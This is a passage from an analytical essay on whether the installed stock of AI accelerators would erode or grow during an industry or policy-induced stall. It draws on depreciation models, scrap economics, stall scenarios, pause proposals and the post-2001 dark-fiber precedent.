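The growth model in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) seems to imply much faster erosion. In the model, AI capacity has a half-life of about seven quarters, while conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, takes roughly a decade to adjust. That half-life does not necessarily mean that half of all AI chips disappear within 21 months.

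The half-life is the time the stock takes to close half the gap to its long-run level, not the time it takes to lose half its capacity. In one of Rice's cases, a compute tax of two percentage points lowers the long-run stock of AI capacity by about a fifth, say from 100 to 80. If the seven-quarter half-life applies to this change, the stock falls to about 90 after seven quarters and 85 after fourteen, and companies keep buying hardware throughout.

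The half-life doesn't determine the depreciation rate in the model either. If depreciation alone set the speed of adjustment, the rate would be:

1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ 7) ≈ 9.4% a quarter

This is about 33% a year. But the speed also depends on how companies change their investment while the stock is away from its long-run level, so the rate Rice assumes could be higher or lower.

Even a correct depreciation rate would measure lost economic value, not the number of chips that still work. Rice starts from the premise that AI hardware becomes economically obsolete much faster than other capital, so maintaining a given stock of compute takes heavy spending. A chip that has lost half its value counts as a loss of capital even if it still runs. That is reasonable for Rice's purpose, which includes explaining why investment in AI hardware swings so much while the stock moves little.

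If buying stops, the gap between value and capacity becomes very large. With no investment, depreciation of 9.4% a quarter would leave 14% of the capital after five years. Over the same period, the cohort example with 2.5-fold annual growth and retirement at six years leaves 60% of the capacity, and failures alone at 1% a year leave 95%. All three figures could describe the same chips, if the first measures their value, the second the capacity their owners keep under a six-year retirement rule, and the third the capacity that would still work if nobody retired any chips.

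Economists also differ widely on the rate. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), another growth model, sets depreciation at 12% for AI capital and 8% for other physical capital, and likewise attributes the higher rate to faster obsolescence. If these are yearly rates, as the conventional 8% suggests, AI capital would take 5.4 years to halve without new investment, about three times as long as Rice's half-life. The two models' rates aren't quite comparable, because the 12% covers software as well as equipment. Neither rate is based on counts of chips that left service.

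Both models also use a constant depreciation rate, whether or not better hardware is arriving. This is convenient while new designs come out every year. But if a stall stopped new designs, the part of depreciation caused by better chips would shrink, and a rate fitted to the boom would be too high.

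## Whether an overhang would erode or build up during a stall

The compute left over when a stall began would disappear within a few years only if owners got rid of working chips without replacing them. They have good reason to get rid of old chips while better ones are on sale, but much less when no better ones are available. Bankruptcies and data center closures could still take some chips out of use, so the size of the overhang depends on the kind of stall.

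### The premises and a dilemma

The erosion argument rests on the premise that accelerators lose their value within a few years. Their price sometimes falls that fast, but it depends on demand as well as age. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* suggests that older GPUs would have rented for much less in 2026 without coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Opinion has also swung quickly. Albergotti's (2026) *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reported that people were worried about a glut in late 2025, but that by April 2026 frontier developers feared they had bought too little. A stall that hurt demand could push prices down just as quickly, so the premise may well hold in that case.

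The second premise, that a chip without value has no capability, is false as it stands. Low prices can lead an owner to switch a chip off, but if someone maintains it, it can be used again when prices recover. Scrapping the chip removes it for good, as a failure beyond repair would.

The third premise is that owners don't replace their chips during a stall. This undercuts the other two, because the arrival of better chips has been the main reason for retiring working ones. Anyone who defends the erosion argument therefore faces a dilemma:

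- If companies keep buying new chips, they may retire old ones, but the purchases add to total capacity.
- If companies stop buying, no new chips arrive to take the old ones' customers or electricity.

Companies might also choose something between these two options and buy only a few chips. Suppose the stall starts with the roughly 43 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, 1% of chips fail each year, and owners retire the rest at six years old. Buying about 7.3 million H100-equivalents a year, 27% of 2026 purchases, would then be enough to have 43 million in place six years later. Smaller purchases could let the stock shrink, but only if owners kept retiring chips on schedule.

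A few new chips can't displace a much larger amount of old capacity by themselves. If customers want 100 units of work and 20 units of new capacity arrive, owners can switch off 20 units of old capacity. They still have 100 units running, plus 20 in reserve if they don't scrap the old chips. Running capacity falls below 100 only if demand falls too.

### Ways the stock could still shrink

Even when electricity is scarce, replacing old chips with ones that do more work per kilowatt increases the building's capacity. Scarce electricity therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma, though Kshirsagar relies on it in CITP's note. At the median gain measured between the H100 and the B200, 10 megawatts of B200s would do about one and a half times the work of 10 megawatts of H100s.

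Capacity shrinks only if the electricity goes to something other than AI. In a long slump, a data center's owner might sell its grid connection to a factory. That would leave the chips without power, and getting it back could take years. Old buildings may also be unable to house new AI systems, although DSHR's Blog (2025) presumes that the next few generations will fit in the most modern sites.

Chips might also stop earning enough to cover their operating costs. Owners would then switch off the least efficient chips first, and the reduced supply of computing would support the rent on those still running. Owners would stop switching chips off once the remaining capacity matched what customers would pay for. A fall in demand would therefore idle only part of the stock, unless almost nobody wanted AI.

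An owner of an idle chip has to decide whether to keep it. Ignoring interest, keeping it makes sense if:

chance of a restart × earnings after a restart > scrap price + cost of storage

Suppose an H100 would fetch $60 as scrap, the price bulk buyers paid for a small-memory V100 in March 2026, and would cost $100 a year to store for three years. Keeping it would then cost the owner $360 in storage and lost scrap value. After a restart, customers would use it 70% of the time for one year, and each hour of use would earn $1 more than the operating cost. The chip would earn about $6,100 in that year, so the owner should keep it if the chance of a restart is more than about 6%. A bankrupt owner might scrap it anyway because it needed the $60 or couldn't pay for storage.

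Shortages of spare parts and lost software support are greater problems in a long stall. Technicians can take parts from failed servers, but pumps, fans and power supplies in servers of the same age may wear out around the same time. The engineers who know the machines and maintain their software may also have left.

Nobody has published a count of how many liquid-cooled racks work after years in storage. The pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111 wrote in *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components* in July 2026 that many GPUs were "collecting dust" while their data centers were unfinished. If that is true, owners already store chips for a while and expect them to work. But those chips were new and still in their packaging, so this is weak evidence about whether a used rack would work after standing idle for five years.

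Finally, the companies that buy new chips may not be the ones that own the old chips. If one cloud company stops buying and a rival doesn't, the rival can take the first company's customers and leave its fleet worthless. The world's capacity still grows, but it shifts to the rival. Second-hand buyers can also keep chips running after the first owner gives up on them. These changes of ownership matter to a developer hoping to start a huge training run, because it would have to rent or buy from whoever had the chips by then.

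### Four kinds of stall

The table gives rough projections for four stalls, in millions of H100-equivalents, each starting from 43 million. These are illustrations, not forecasts. In all four, 1% of chips fail each year. When new chips are on sale, owners scrap old ones after six years. When purchases stop, owners keep their chips unless forced to retire them. The last column shows all the capacity lost since the stall began.

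| Stall | Years | Running | Switched off but maintained | Failed or scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training gains stop, services grow | 1 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 | 81 | 0 | 3 |
| | 6 | 79 | 0 | 45 |
| Demand falls, purchases stop | 1 | 30 | 11 | 2 |
| | 3 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| | 6 | 28 | 6 | 8 |
| Owners fail, sites close | 1 | 26 | 17 | 0 |
| | 3 | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| | 6 | 32 | 0 | 11 |
| Policy limits training, chip sales continue | 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
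| | 3 | 121 | 0 | 3 |
| | 6 | 158 | 0 | 47 |

Owners scrap by far the most capacity in the two stalls where the total grows.

**Training gains stop, services grow.** Developers stop making larger training runs but sell more and more services from their existing models. The table assumes that purchases fall by half, to 13.5 million H100-equivalents a year, and stay there. A smaller fall is also plausible, because in December 2025 Alpine Macro expected inference demand to grow much faster than training demand, according to Fortune (2025). Rents would probably dip in the first year as developers moved training chips to inference. By the third year, rents would depend mostly on how fast services grew, though rents on older chips would keep falling as better chips came out.

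By the sixth year, owners have retired every chip they had at the start, but capacity is still 84% higher than it was then. Nearly all of it is in use, so a developer who found a better way to train models could use the chips only by outbidding customers for them or giving up the revenue it earns from them.

For the case where demand falls and purchases stop, the table assumes that owners switch off 30% of capacity at once and scrap a tenth of the idle chips each year. Rents would fall most in the first year, to around the operating cost of the least efficient chips still running. Deliveries of chips already on order, which the table leaves out, would make the glut worse. By the third year, few owners would have a reason to retire more chips, and by the sixth, rents might recover a little as failures reduced supply.

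After six years, 81% of the original capacity is running or ready to restart. This capacity would also be easier to gather than in a boom. The 11 million H100-equivalents idle after one year are nearly three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had at the end of 2025.

The erosion argument is strongest if owners in this stall still retire accelerators at six years old, since none would be left after six years. But they would have to discard the entire 2026 cohort, most of it still working, with no replacements.

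**Owners go bankrupt and sites close.** Suppose the owners of 40% of capacity go bankrupt in the first year and their chips are switched off. By the third year, new owners have restarted half of those chips, stored a quarter and scrapped the rest. By the sixth year, they have scrapped the stored chips too. Nobody buys new chips. Sale prices would collapse at first, but rents might hold up for the surviving owners because so many competing chips would be off. Rents would fall later, as the new owners restarted chips they had bought cheaply.

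A 40% share is pessimistic, because the largest owners have other profitable businesses. Even so, three quarters of the capacity is still running after six years. The losses depend heavily on whether creditors can sell whole data centers, because a new owner can restart a complete site. Chips pulled out of their servers sell for little and are more likely to be scrapped.

In one scenario, a law or treaty caps the size of training runs, but companies keep buying 27 million H100-equivalents a year for other work. Owners retire old chips on schedule, and rental prices probably fall each year as supply grows. Capacity reaches almost three times its starting level after three years and 3.7 times after six. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that purchases stop growing. If purchases grew 2.5-fold once more, capacity would reach 110 million H100-equivalents after one year.

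The best-developed plan of this sort is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back AI software from about 2030 while they build far more compute under mutual inspection. The stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought. Forethought objects that the extra hardware would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute lets AI improve itself about five times faster. On that estimate, AI would improve itself 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

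*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons for building anyway: inspectors can watch data centers more easily than they can stop ideas from leaking, and spare compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The post also reports another co-author's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. To limit the danger, each country would build its new data centers where the other could destroy them, and would keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage" as a backup. The plan therefore depends on stored chips remaining usable for years, which nobody has tested at scale.

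In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses an example to show how much compute growth during a pause could matter. Both sides respect the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A rival six months behind the leader would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after a 24-month pause it would need only 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls only by about half even though compute grows 16-fold, partly because the model assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

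A companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. By its formulas, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only about five months, because the developer resumes with four times the compute. If compute had stayed level during the pause and grown again afterwards, the delay would be the full 12 months. If a quarter of it had been lost, the delay would be almost 14. Compared with level compute, growth during the pause therefore shortens the delay by about seven months, while losing a quarter of the stock lengthens it by less than two. This conclusion depends on compute growing during the pause. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption, and it would not hold if the pause hurt chip sales.

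Forethought's alternative is to pause hardware by banning new compute and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. It argues that companies could add compute later if they needed it, whereas owners would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centers. Under that policy, the installed stock would shrink slowly, much as it does when purchases stop for lack of demand.

### Unused fiber after 2001

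People who expect leftover chips to be useful often point to the optical fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that many of these companies had spent $1 million a mile or more and then ran out of money before they could connect customers, leaving an estimated 95% of the cable unused.

The figure exaggerates how much of the investment was wasted. Carriers left many fibers dark on purpose because the fiber itself was a small part of the cost and they wanted room to grow, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that OFS Fitel, a fiber maker, also disputed claims that carriers had lit only 5% of fiber and used only 3% of active capacity. OFS had an interest in disputing them, since customers with too much fiber don't buy more.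 Still, there was clearly a large surplus.

When more than 60 telecom companies failed between 2001 and 2003, other companies bought their fiber and used it at lower prices, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. By April 2006, internet telephone calls were helping to fill the unused "dark" fiber, Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites the same networks as an example of a bubble that left something lasting, because they later carried streaming and video calls.

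The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studied internet traffic during the boom, had the impression that much of the fiber from around 2000 was never lit, because better fiber came on the market (*The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, 2023). Carriers had often laid four conduits and filled only one, and some later ran new fiber through the empty ones. This is an informed guess, and Odlyzko asked for real data on it. It is consistent with Communications of the ACM, which describes miles of 1990s fiber still unlit while companies lay new cable.

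If Odlyzko is right, the conduits kept their usefulness better than the fiber inside them. The closest equivalents for AI are buildings with grid connections and cooling, which would last through a long stall, and many of them could take new chips. But better fiber displaced the old fiber only because people were still making and buying the better kind, so total capacity rose even in the case of fiber.

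Chips are worse to be left with than fiber. A carrier can send more data through an old fiber by replacing the equipment at its ends, but an accelerator can't perform more operations per second than its design allows. Idle fiber also needs little care. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* makes a similar point about railways, which were useful for decades after their bubble, and argues that an AI crash would probably leave less behind. That comparison is fair over 20 years, but the fiber surplus was already coming into use five years after the crash, and at the failure rates operators have reported, most accelerators would still work after five years.

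### The published debate on overhangs

Writers on AI safety have argued about overhangs mainly to decide whether a pause would backfire, and most were thinking of future chips. For AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for other technologies that progressed unusually fast after a pause imposed from outside, because their inputs had kept improving during it. He checked several hundred graphs and found only one that came close to showing this pattern.

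The land speed record is one candidate for an overhang. It did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Someone then put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose extremely fast for two years but never quite reached its old trend, and then it paused again. Alcohol consumption after Prohibition, another candidate, shows no sign of a jump, since Americans drank less when the ban ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920.

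Heninger gives some reasons why overhangs may be rare. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other rules. Investors and students lose interest in a field that governments have stopped. And the inputs may not keep improving, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs. A reader replied that in most technologies the bottleneck was research on the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI paused.

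The reader has a point about the bottleneck, but the claim about cheaper compute assumes what Heninger doubts. Both discuss inputs that improve during a pause, but neither addresses whether inputs people already own would last through one. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) gives a closer precedent for installed hardware, attributing the sudden spread of the World Wide Web to the computers and modems that people already had. No pause preceded the web's spread, but it shows how fast a new use can spread when the machines are in place.

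Zach Stein-Perlman's list of cruxes, published by AI Impacts, bears more directly on installed chips because he focuses on what developers could scale up quickly. He argues that a cap on training leads to faster progress later only if progress can largely catch up and either the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it. A cap could end suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a rival country's progress frightened the government into repealing it. A cap that rose gradually would release the overhang in small steps.

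He also expects a paused developer to catch up only partly, because AI progress brings in revenue, attracts researchers and provides tools that speed up the next round of work, and a paused developer gets less of all three. These effects limit how well a developer could use an overhang, whether its chips are old or new, but the chips would still exist.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post thinks the more important overhang is in running models. The reader guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but needs only about eight to run. At those numbers, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that if training takes the most compute, the end of a training run frees the hardware to run large numbers of fast AIs. This argument is about chips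 already installed, so it applies even without a stall, though a stall would leave more of them free. The book's website argues that this is no reason to hurry, because developers are too far from knowing how to make such AIs safe.

The LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which is about future chips, algorithms and organizations, argues that a pause in large training runs would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress. Chipmakers would spend less on research and factories, fewer people would enter the field, and many of the steps missed during the pause would later have to happen one after another. It predicts that working through the overhang would take long enough that little time for safety research would be lost.

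In reply, one reader calculates that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, because Nvidia would release three new chips, each four times better than the last. If software improved equally fast and spending doubled each year, the largest run could be about 32,000 times bigger. The hardware figure is far too high. At Epoch AI's rate, performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so it would grow 2.3 times in three years. Even the faster rate from 2023 to 2025 would give only 3.3 times.

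Other, stronger replies argue that a realistic pause would probably cover only the largest training runs, and that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. The author answers that Nvidia plans its research and production around the demand it expects, so losing its most eager customers would still matter. If demand for services holds up during a stall, the replies better describe what would happen to chips. If that demand also collapses, the post's argument about investment is much stronger, but the chips already in place would remain.

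### Better chips after a stall, and how soon they could arrive

Even severe erosion of the installed stock wouldn't necessarily reduce the whole overhang. When work resumed, the capacity available would be roughly:

surviving installed capacity + (spending on new chips × performance per dollar)

If demand fell and purchases stopped, about 38 million H100-equivalents would remain after three years, counting the idle ones. If designs had kept improving at Epoch AI's long-run rate, the money that bought 27 million in 2026 would then buy 62 million, bringing the total to 100 million. Even if every old chip had been scrapped, the new ones would exceed the 43 million in place when the stall began.

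If nobody had paid for better designs in the meantime, the same money would buy only 27 million, and the old chips would make up most of the total. So leftover chips matter most when designs haven't improved, which is also when owners would have had the least reason to scrap them.

The formula says nothing about time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each step of an expansion usually takes:

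| Step | Usual lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | About six months |
| Building a data center | One to two years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | Two to three years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About two years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

On average, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. There are exceptions, such as xAI, which finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. But these estimates come from a period when suppliers were busy. After a long slump, chip factories might have switched production lines to other products, and Nvidia and its suppliers might have lost many of their engineers. New chips could then take more than six months to arrive, even for a buyer with plenty of money.

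A developer resuming work would therefore depend almost entirely on installed chips for the first half year or more. It could put the first new chips into existing buildings, which would save the time of building data centers and power plants, as long as those buildings still had electricity. Larger gains would have to wait for factories. The exception is a stall caused by policy while chip sales continue, because the factories would still be running and the newest chips would already be installed when the limit ended.
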